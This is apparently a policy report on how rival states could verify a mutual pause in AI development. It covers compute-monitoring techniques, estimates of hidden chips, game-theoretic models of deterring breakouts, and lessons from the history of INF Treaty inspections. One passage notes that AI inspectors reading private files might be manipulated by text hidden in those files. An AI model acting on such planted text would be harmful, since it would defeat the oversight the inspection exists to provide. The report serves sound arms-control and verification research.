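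| Re-running samples of computation | Whether the owner's log of its computing is true | Pilot on one rack of servers | No firm date | In principle, only a verdict |
| Security features in chips | Which software and model a chip is running | On sale, but not secure against a state | Under two years for one add-on device, by a 2024 estimate | A few agreed facts |
| AI inspectors | Whether logs or outputs break a rule | Demonstrations | No estimate | In principle, only a verdict |

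*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable" but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with laboratory tests that destroy samples of the hardware, is not yet feasible.

The security features in today's chips can prove to an outsider that a machine is running the expected software and model. But the outsider has to trust the company that designed the chip, and the features give only limited protection against someone who can physically attack the machine. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current versions are also generally impractical for the largest models. These features may satisfy a commercial customer, but Beijing is unlikely to trust an American chip to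 verify what an American laboratory is doing.

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years is for a tamper-resistant processor that engineers would attach to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* provides the estimate for taps and sets out a design for one. Both estimates describe how long the engineering would take once the work is funded, and getting from a demonstration device to thousands of installed ones would take much more work.

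### Chips that nobody has declared

To estimate how many chips could be hidden, Koopmanschap and Barten used figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to small or unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, or 5 per cent of the total. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5 per cent to remain untraced under Plan A, but that plan assumes both governments force companies to cooperate. Beijing might trust the count less than Washington does, because companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea hold many of the records. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the two powers would check each other's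 enforcement.

Governments could first practise verification on export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates background checks on customers as established and not invasive. It rates video tours of data centres, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established but relatively invasive. If the United States used both to track its exported chips, it would learn how often they fail before a treaty depended on them.

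Satellites can reliably identify a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs a large and distinctive cooling plant. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public information.

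How much a hidden site matters depends on the height of the cap. Published proposals have suggested limits on a single training run of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If each hidden chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a rough figure for training on an H100, it would take this long to break them:

| Hidden chips | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
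| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Satellites would do little to enforce the lowest cap, the one Scher and colleagues chose, because 10,000 hidden chips could exceed it in three or four days. Enforcement would have to rely on chip records, spies and informers. The same chips would take eight years to exceed the highest cap, so inspectors could concentrate on large, easily visible sites.

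A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would still permit a model trained with about 250 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1. The cap would also have to come down as algorithms improved. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. 10,000 hidden chips could then do that much computation in three and a half months.

### How re-running a sample works

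An inspector who can't watch every computation in a data centre can pick a few at random and repeat them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how two hostile governments might do this without either seeing the other's secrets. Suppose the United States wants to check that a Chinese data centre is running only approved models and not training new ones. (China would do the same in American data centres.)

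1. Guards, cameras and sensors seal off a group of servers, so that data can enter and leave only through known cables.
2. A glass splitter in each cable copies the passing light to an American tap. The tap converts each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can turn back into the data. Any change to the data produces a different hash. Only the hashes leave the building.
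3. The Chinese operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is sending out nothing else. It keeps the traffic, along with a log of what each stretch was, such as a user's question to a particular model and the reply.
4. At some later date, the Americans choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data, and can't substitute something more innocent because the hash would be wrong.
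5. The data go into an isolated room inside the data centre, which holds three sets of computers: one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set repeats the computation using the model and settings in the log, then compares the result with the original. The powerful machines that do the repeating never receive the original result, so they can't just copy it.
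6. Software checks whether the work complied with the deal. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets of computers agree, and it contains little more than a pass or a fail.

If the operator can't produce the right data, it fails the test. If the repeated computation gives a different result, either the log is false or something has malfunctioned. If the sets of computers get different results, the test is inconclusive and the two sides have to investigate.

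The design is clever because it doesn't need a chip that both governments trust. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Here, the only parts both sides must be able to inspect are components such as the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

Sampling also keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the log entries is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

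*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of entries are false, 100 checks have a 63 per cent chance of catching the cheat and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance. If 0.1 per cent are false, a 95 per cent chance requires 3,000 checks. These odds don't depend on the size of the data centre, but the amount of cheating that can escape grows with it. If the entries represent equal amounts of work, falsifying 0.1 per cent of them in a fleet of 200,000 chips would hide the output of 200 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months.

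The formula assumes that every false entry fails the check and every true one passes. But computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. To allow an exact repeat, the operator must record the type of chip, the software, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated an exact repeat on a small model, with four billion parameters. If one honest computation in 10,000 still failed to match (an invented figure), an audit of 3,000 samples would raise a false alarm about a quarter of the time. A cheat could then blame every failure on faulty equipment, unless the two sides had already agreed how to investigate failures.

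The method suits data centres that run finished models, where each sealed group can be as small as a few hundred chips. Monitoring training is harder because inspectors would have to seal off a much larger group, possibly the whole cluster, or tap the far faster cables inside it. Nobody yet knows how to install the taps securely at scale.

Confirming that a log is accurate is also easier than deciding whether the work it records broke the rules. Cankaya would leave the harder judgements to AI inspectors. In one existing design, the inspector reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such an inspector might raise too many false alarms, and text hidden in the files might manipulate it.

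Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, might eventually replace the isolated room. They let an owner prove that a model produced a given output without revealing the model's weights. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that an owner with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them for these proofs. If no proof failed in a day, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation.

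### Pilots and hostile tests

Amodo is building a pilot of re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with a method called DiFR, which tests statistically whether a model produced a given output and so doesn't need an exact match. The company is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that an operator has wiped a machine's memory.

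The startup Lucid Computing has concentrated on testing verification equipment against attackers. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with 16 H100 chips that do real work in a government-funded research institute while attackers try to defeat the monitoring. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute writes the plan of attack without showing it to Lucid Computing, and the results will be published even if the equipment fails. The project will last 18 months.

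Both accounts describe work in progress, and neither includes results from an attack. Lucid Computing also reports the grades from Amodo's review of the field. According to those grades, the basic methods for re-computation have made significant progress, but work on physical security, securing the computers that repeat the calculations, and making sure taps are properly installed is "not on track", and hostile testing of re-computation has not started.

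The Lucid Computing pilot aims, among other things, to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent. Even if it meets this target, an error of that size in a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000 of them, so power meters would need support from other tools. Lucid Computing says that its system is not fit for a treaty and can't detect undeclared chips, and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips.

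Even if a test in Europe succeeded, Washington and Beijing might not accept the equipment. Their channel for AI incidents doesn't commit either of them to allowing taps or inspectors.

### Which deals could be checked today

A limit on building large new data centres could start soonest. Each side could check it by satellite, and chip records would help show whether the other side was putting the same computing power into smaller sites.

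Inspectors could also verify a complete halt at declared sites, because they can see whether the chips are off. A less costly version would replace only the fast network cables. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Both versions need trained inspectors and a rival that lets them in, and neither deals with hidden chips.

Rival powers could only partly check a duty to declare large training runs. Each side could compare the other's declarations with the big sites it can see, but it couldn't tell from outside whether a site serving ordinary customers was also training an undeclared model. A cap has the same weakness at known sites unless inspectors are present, and a lower cap also depends more on finding nearly every chip.

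The targeted pacing that IFP wants can't be reliably verified yet. Verification would depend on whole-lab inspection or AI inspectors, and no one has tested either against a state determined to cheat.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by starting with strict rules and relaxing them as the tools improve. Inspectors would be on site with the chips from the first day, and better monitoring would later allow companies to use more of their chips with fewer visits. A deal wouldn't have to wait for that monitoring, but until it arrived, both sides would have to accept more inspections and tighter limits on chip use.

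## Whether monitoring makes a promise to pause believable

Neither government will accept inspectors and idle chips unless it expects the other to keep its promise. Gan, an economist, used a model to work out how much monitoring would justify that expectation in one example, a three-year pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the model is more useful for showing what makes a pause last than for predicting how long one would last.

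### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Each country either keeps the pause or secretly advances. Its payoff depends on what the other does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (mutual restraint) | 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (successful breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan calculates these payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. Each expects half of that control, worth 2, unless one side breaks out successfully and takes it all. The assumed chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint therefore gives each country 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race gives each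 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful breakout gives the side that advanced 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the side that waited 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

With no monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0 each. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating in time can resume its own work, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. That is no better than the 2.5 from restraint once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

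The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is the gain from an uncaught breakout divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a caught one. Here a cheat stands to gain only 0.7 and to lose 1.5, so a chance of about 0.32 is enough. In the 100-point illustration the threshold was 0.69 because a cheat had much more to gain than to lose.

Gan measures the intensity of monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme. Over a response window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the least monitoring that deters cheating is

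*m* = ln(2.2/1.5)/12 = 0.383/12 ≈ 0.0319 findings a month.

At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

The gain from the deal limits how much monitoring the two countries will pay for. Each gets 1.5 more from restraint than from a race, and each pays 27*m* for monitoring at intensity *m*. Above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month, monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. A deal is therefore possible at any intensity from 0.0319 to 0.0556. At the lower end, each country pays 0.86 and keeps 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

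*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals that race even though they expect the race to leave them worse off, and argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the underlying payoffs. That objection applies to a promise without monitoring, but monitoring reduces the average payoff from cheating from 3.2 to 2.5. Gan's deal can hold even though a successful breakout remains the best outcome for whoever achieves it.

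Even with monitoring, the two sides may not trust each other. If each expects the other to cheat, both still do better by racing. Gan shows that mutual restraint and mutual racing can each be stable.

### Most breakouts would still succeed

If monitors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, a country that tries one has a 68 per cent chance of success. The deal is safe only because neither country wants to try, and a small misjudgement could change that. If one government valued control at 5 instead of 4, deterring it would take a 39 per cent chance of detection.

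A cautious government might want monitoring that would stop most breakouts. Keeping a breakout's chance of success below 10 per cent would take 0.192 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the deal. Under the most intensive monitoring both countries would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would still have a 51 per cent chance of success. Monitoring would have to become about 70 per cent cheaper before both would pay to meet the 10 per cent standard.

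### Why the response window shrinks

The follower in Gan's model advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but diffusion slows as the gap closes and less remains to copy. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

During the pause neither side's models improve, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began, and the leader's models are no further ahead, so the follower catches up in 5.74 months.

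| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | What each country keeps after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Pausing leaves each country better off than racing only until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). By month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would be left with a payoff of 0.70, less than it gets from racing. Plan A's full pause would last five years, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

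A fixed standard for detection fails for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect any violation within a year, which is adequate on the first day. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the cheating was detected.

The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

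| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control from a race | 10.8 |
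| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as compute grows, and 12 months of progress is decisive | 12.4 |

In the half-cost case, the model stops applying at month 31.8. After that, the three-year pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Ready-made verification could make monitoring cheaper by the time the pause begins and avoid wasting the early months, when the window is longest. If inspectors needed a year after signing to start work, their monitoring would be worth its cost for only about seven months.

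### Rivals that are nearly equal

Cheap monitoring matters most when the follower relies on its own research, because its progress then doesn't slow as it catches up. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a deal would need a window of only 3.45 months, and the two countries could at least begin the deal.

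Rivals with equal capability have no gap to close, so how long a deal lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. The deal lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but no deal holds if six months is enough.

The United States and China may be closer to equality than the leader and follower in Gan's main example. In that example, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. IFP estimates that American companies have about ten times as much computing power available as Chinese companies. If Chinese companies used theirs equally well, their research would run at roughly a third of American speed. That speed falls between those in two of Gan's cases, in which the deal lasts 8.0 and 2.5 months.

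### What Gan assumes

Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also invented. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The main example assumes a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own breakout. In the model, monitoring never raises a false alarm, and its cost leaves out the secrets that inspectors would learn.

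Gan may also make the deal look more fragile than it is by counting the follower's breakout as a success once the follower passes the paused leader. In the same model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead.

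Gan also assumes that the cheat could run its normal research programme in secret, but it would probably have to leave most of its chips where inspectors could see them. If the follower had to rely on the 1.5 per cent of its chips that might go untraced under Plan A, its research capacity would fall to about an eighth of its normal level. Gan's equations then give a response window of about 24 months at the start of the pause and about 12 months after three years. Good chip records would in effect delay the shrinking of this window by three years. A programme that small would also be harder to find, which would offset some of the benefit.

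Gan may, however, overstate how long the deal would hold, because he or she examines each review date separately and always values restraint at 2.5. If both governments could foresee the deal collapsing in month 19, they would value restraint in month 12 less, and cheating would become attractive earlier. Gan does not solve for repeated renewals, which might also help sustain restraint because each side would have future cooperation to lose.

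### When the threat to resume isn't believable

Detection deters a country from cheating only if it expects the other country to respond by resuming development. In Gan's example this response is believable because a race is worth 1.0 to the complying country and waiting is worth only 0.6. But resuming development also increases the risk of a catastrophe. With the other numbers unchanged, a complying country that put the risk of catastrophe from a two-sided race above about 53 per cent would rather let the cheat win, and a cheat that worked this out beforehand would not be deterred.

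The AI Futures Project's scenario, which supplied some of Gan's inputs, is more dangerous than that. Gan calculates that a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader's threat to race is not believable at first. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers that risk, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The deal then holds until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the first day. But restraint brings such a small gain that the deal lasts only a few days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

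Governments that are very afraid of a race may therefore need a response other than joining one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, which they think would be fairly easy. If they are right, a complying country could stop a breakout without taking the same risks as the cheating country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that cyberattacks would work. If they don't, the other obvious way to stop a rival's data centres is to bomb them.

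### Leaving openly

A country can also announce that it is leaving, which gives monitors nothing to discover. Gan does not model this case. In the example, an open exit returns both countries to a race worth 1.0. They keep more than that under the deal until month 18.9, so neither should want to leave before then unless its interests or its government change.

The main danger is how fast the race would restart after a pause. With compute doubling every six months, a three-year pause would end with 64 times as much compute as it began with. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that countries could immediately use this unrestricted compute for methods the deal had forbidden. A country that had planned its exit would have its first training runs ready. Its rival would learn about them at once but would still be weeks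 or months behind.

### Striking first

A side that sees the balance moving against it may consider using force. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined how this could happen as states approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They considered three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, so the leader may be the more dangerous side.

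According to a later RAND study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the decision to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The risk of attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first to develop it will stay ahead.

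A monitored pause should reduce some of these pressures by slowing the visible shift in power and giving each side evidence about the other's intentions. The evidence need not be complete. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that merely making rivals more confident that they won't be trampled might keep them from starting a preventive war.

But inspections also show an attacker where the chips are. RAND recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that an attack would achieve less, whereas the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would gather almost all AI chips into monitored buildings. Governments can harden a monitored building, but dispersing the chips would make inspection harder. Negotiators would have to decide whether they worried more about an attack or about cheating that inspectors might miss.

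The risk of war may be highest when monitoring succeeds in detecting a breakout. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing, but they think war would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. An inspector who discovers a breakout provides that evidence, and the less time leaders have to respond, the less chance they have to try anything short of war.

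In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block them all. If that is right, a state that falls behind can still deter an invasion and has less reason to strike. In the same volume, Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear of losing their nuclear deterrent could still lead them to attack.

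### Limits set by breakout time

If the danger comes from a shrinking response window, negotiators could set a minimum length for that window in the deal. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did something similar by limiting Iran's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

The two sides in an AI deal could choose a dangerous capability, such as fully automated AI research, and estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach it using permitted models and chips. They would then adjust the limits on models and chips to keep that time above an agreed minimum. They could allow more capable models if they allowed fewer chips, and would have to tighten the limits whenever somebody found a more efficient training method.

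Gan's equations suggest that limiting the stock of chips could help a lot. In the main scenario, a leader working at full speed with a growing stock would need 18 months to get from the start of the pause to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This would take about 32 months if the treaty froze the stock, and three years if it cut the stock by about a quarter. The follower's catch-up time would also stop shrinking, so the deal would no longer have a fixed expiry date.

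The burden falls on ordinary business, as with the other blunt limits that IFP hopes to avoid. Tightening the rules later would also be hard. If a new training method made the permitted models too dangerous, the two sides might have to delete them, and neither could easily prove that it had kept no copies.

Breakout time is also much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Experts can calculate how quickly a set of centrifuges will enrich a stock of uranium, and the uranium already enriched doesn't speed up the rest of the work. AI models help to build their successors, so progress accelerates by an amount nobody can predict well. With a target of two or three years, governments might still have a year to respond even if the estimate were badly wrong. But each side would have a reason to dispute the estimates, since the leader would want generous limits on models and the follower would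 want generous limits on chips.

### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie consider fitting AI chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case. In a verification-based deal, the processor would report how the chip had been used, and governments would respond to violations. In a ruleset-based deal, the processor would block forbidden work, and changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states.

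Building the treaty's rules into AI chips would address the risk that a government openly withdraws. The rules would still limit its existing chips, so it would have to manufacture new ones without them, which would take time and give its rivals a chance to react.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based deal would probably be more stable than one that relies on hard limits built into chips. If one state found a way around the built-in limits, its rivals' chips would remain locked while its own ran freely. It could also refuse to sign any change that would release them. Under a verification-based deal, the rivals could resume work as soon as they discovered the breach, so cheating would gain a state less.

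They express this in a simple model, in which a state keeps the deal if

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

*W* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the present balance of power, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to defect wins. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, the deal holds as long as *p* is below 74 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when rivals can respond at once and an 80 per cent chance when built-in limits lock their chips. Only the second figure is above the threshold, so the state would cheat only if the limits were built in.

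The model makes deals look somewhat too stable because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes racing less frightening and cheating more attractive. The result is also sensitive to *W*. If winning is worth twice as much as the present balance, *p* has to stay below 0.56.

Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification also depends on speed. They accept that built-in limits would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded, but nearly continuous reporting would leave it only hours, and they find it implausible that this would be enough. The monitoring in Gan's example takes an average of 31 months to reach a finding, so a cheating state could build a long lead under a verification-based deal too. Aarne and Petrie's argument applies to mature reporting devices on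 nearly all chips, and nobody has built such devices yet.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same project, describes a compromise in which each state would lock its chips to agreed rules for a fixed period, on condition that its rival did the same, and would renew the commitment well before it ran out. If states made two-year commitments and renewed them after one year, a state that meant to leave would give at least a year's notice by failing to renew. The locks would also expire, so a state that was cheated would not remain bound indefinitely. It would still be at a disadvantage until its locks expired, which is a reason to keep the periods short.

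Governments could begin limiting breakout time with chip records and inspectors, but they can't suddenly add secure processors to millions of chips already in use. If compute doubles every six months, though, chips installed in the previous two years provide about 94 per cent of the total. So if manufacturers began fitting the processors two years before a deal, most compute would be covered when it was signed.

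## How long arms control took to go from agreement to inspection

Fitting processors to chips two years before a deal means starting before leaders have agreed on anything. In the main arms control treaties, governments usually agreed on limits first and built much of the inspection system afterwards. The INF Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START I cut the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons worldwide. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs.

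The figures in brackets are months since the previous step, to the nearest month.

| Treaty | Political agreement | Signing | Entry into force | First inspection | Months from signing to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 18 September 1987 | 8 December 1987 (3) | 1 June 1988 (6) | 1–2 July 1988 (1) | 7 |
| START I | 10 December 1987 | 31 July 1991 (44) | 5 December 1994 (40) | March 1995 (3) | 43 |
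| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 September 1992 | 13 January 1993 (4) | 29 April 1997 (52) | June 1997 (1) | 53 |
| NPT safeguards | 12 June 1968 | 1 July 1968 (under 1) | 5 March 1970 (20) | Not before February 1972 (23) | At least 43 |

The dates of political agreement are the least comparable, so the interval from signing to first inspection is a fairer measure. For the INF Treaty, the agreement date is the day the two foreign ministers announced an agreement in principle (Reagan Library, 1987). For START I, it is the summit where Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to finish a treaty based on 50 per cent cuts. They hoped to sign it in the first half of 1988, according to the Reagan Library's summit statement, but missed that target by three years. For the other two treaties, the date is when diplomats approved a finished text, after most of the bargaining. Talks on the Chemical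 Weapons Convention had by then gone on for more than a decade.

### Building an inspection agency in five months

For more than 30 years, American governments had been asking Moscow to accept on-site inspections. When Soviet negotiators put them into a draft treaty in April 1987, the United States had nobody to carry them out. The two sides had a little practice from a 1986 agreement on observing large military exercises in Europe, but it led to only five inspections in 1987, one of them American. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 in its first year, according to the inspection agency's official history, Harahan (1993), *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

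The Pentagon had studies of on-site inspection, including Baker, Hart and Doherty's *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, which one of its agencies had sponsored under a 1983 contract. But a ten-person military task force received its guidelines for an inspection organisation only on 1 December 1987, a week before the treaty was signed. Its leader, General Eugene Daniel, remembered having no money, people or structure, "just an operational concept". The task force wanted the Defense Department to run the new body because the department had 3.3 million people to draw on, while the government's arms control agency had 188.

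Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. Its director, General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 staff joined him a week later in a borrowed office in Washington. Planners expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Lajoie had no time to develop a thorough training programme, so he picked 20 team leaders whose judgement he trusted. Most had at least 15 years of military service and spoke Russian. By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors, but it was short of support staff, and people were working 60 to 70 hours a week.

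Meanwhile, Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev, were still settling how inspections would work. In three rounds of talks between March and May, their delegations resolved more than a hundred questions, including how inspectors' aircraft would refuel and whether an inspector could carry a compass. The two governments adopted the resulting procedures provisionally and didn't sign a full agreement on them until December 1989.

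Practice inspections began on 7 April. Two of Lajoie's senior officers wanted to postpone them because several team leaders weren't available, but Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. American teams rehearsed at the American missile sites, speaking Russian and following the treaty's procedures, while colleagues practised escorting them. Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, later said that making mistakes in rehearsal had helped them immeasurably. The Soviet Union held similar exercises.

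The inspectors' equipment was simple. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* listed tape measures, flashlights, weight scales and cameras. The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July and named the site it wanted to see, an SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa in what is now Belarus. The Soviet hosts then had nine hours to take the team there. The inspection began at one minute past midnight, Greenwich time, on 2 July and took about eight of the 24 hours allowed.

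Over the next two months, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. At times, fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff were left in Washington. Congress later stated in a law (published by GovInfo) that the agency was best suited to keep a database of people with the skills for future inspections. Such a database would have saved the next director some of the searching that Lajoie had to do.

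### The scanner that arrived late

Continuous monitoring at factory gates started in the same week. On 2 July, American inspectors began watching the exits of the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and patrolling its perimeter of nearly five kilometres. Soviet inspectors began the same work at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, on 5 July, having waited until after the American national holiday. Neither team could go inside the plant it was watching.

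The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, and the X-ray scanner to tell them apart was still in development when the agency opened. Until it arrived, inspectors measured railcars by hand and could have a missile canister opened eight times a year. Hughes, the contractor that would operate the equipment, won its contract only in June 1988, and its first staff reached Votkinsk in mid-August. Soviet officials had to approve the scanner's technical documents and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings for it. The final component was not installed until January 1990.

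Then the Soviet side objected to the American plans for storing the images, to the operating procedures and to the radiation safeguards. When a missile left the plant on 1 March, Soviet officials would not let the inspectors scan it. The railcar carrying it sat in the American compound for eight days before the plant took it away, and two more missiles left the plant without being scanned. The American secretary of state protested, and experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk working out a compromise. The scanner was in use by the end of March, 21 months after inspectors arrived and almost 28 months after the signing.

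Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a deal that new ways of verifying missiles helped to make possible. The dates support only a modest version of that claim. Votkinsk had no working scanner until more than two years after the leaders signed, and the treaty operated anyway. The negotiators had secured the right to install one, along with cruder checks to use in the meantime. Moscow's change of mind about inspections seems to have mattered more than the scanner. By 1987, according to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet side was making most of the proposals for still more intrusive inspections.

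An AI deal might not have such a good stopgap. An inspector can do part of the scanner's job by measuring a missile's length and diameter with a tape measure. Counting chips or checking that they are switched off is about as simple, but an inspector has no similarly simple way to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

### Where the months went

Governments did several of these jobs at once, so adding up the time each took would exaggerate the delay. A ready-made inspectorate saves time only if the other jobs would be finished before a new inspectorate could be set up.

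The inspectorate for the INF Treaty was ready just before it was needed. Most of the practice inspections were over by mid-May, the Senate approved the treaty on 27 May, and the treaty then imposed a 30-day wait before inspections could start. But inspection terms had already delayed the Senate. Some experts had expected the treaty to be in force by 1 April. A Senate committee endorsed it on 30 March by 17 votes to 2, yet the full Senate put off its final debate until the two governments had clarified nine points in an exchange of notes in mid-May.

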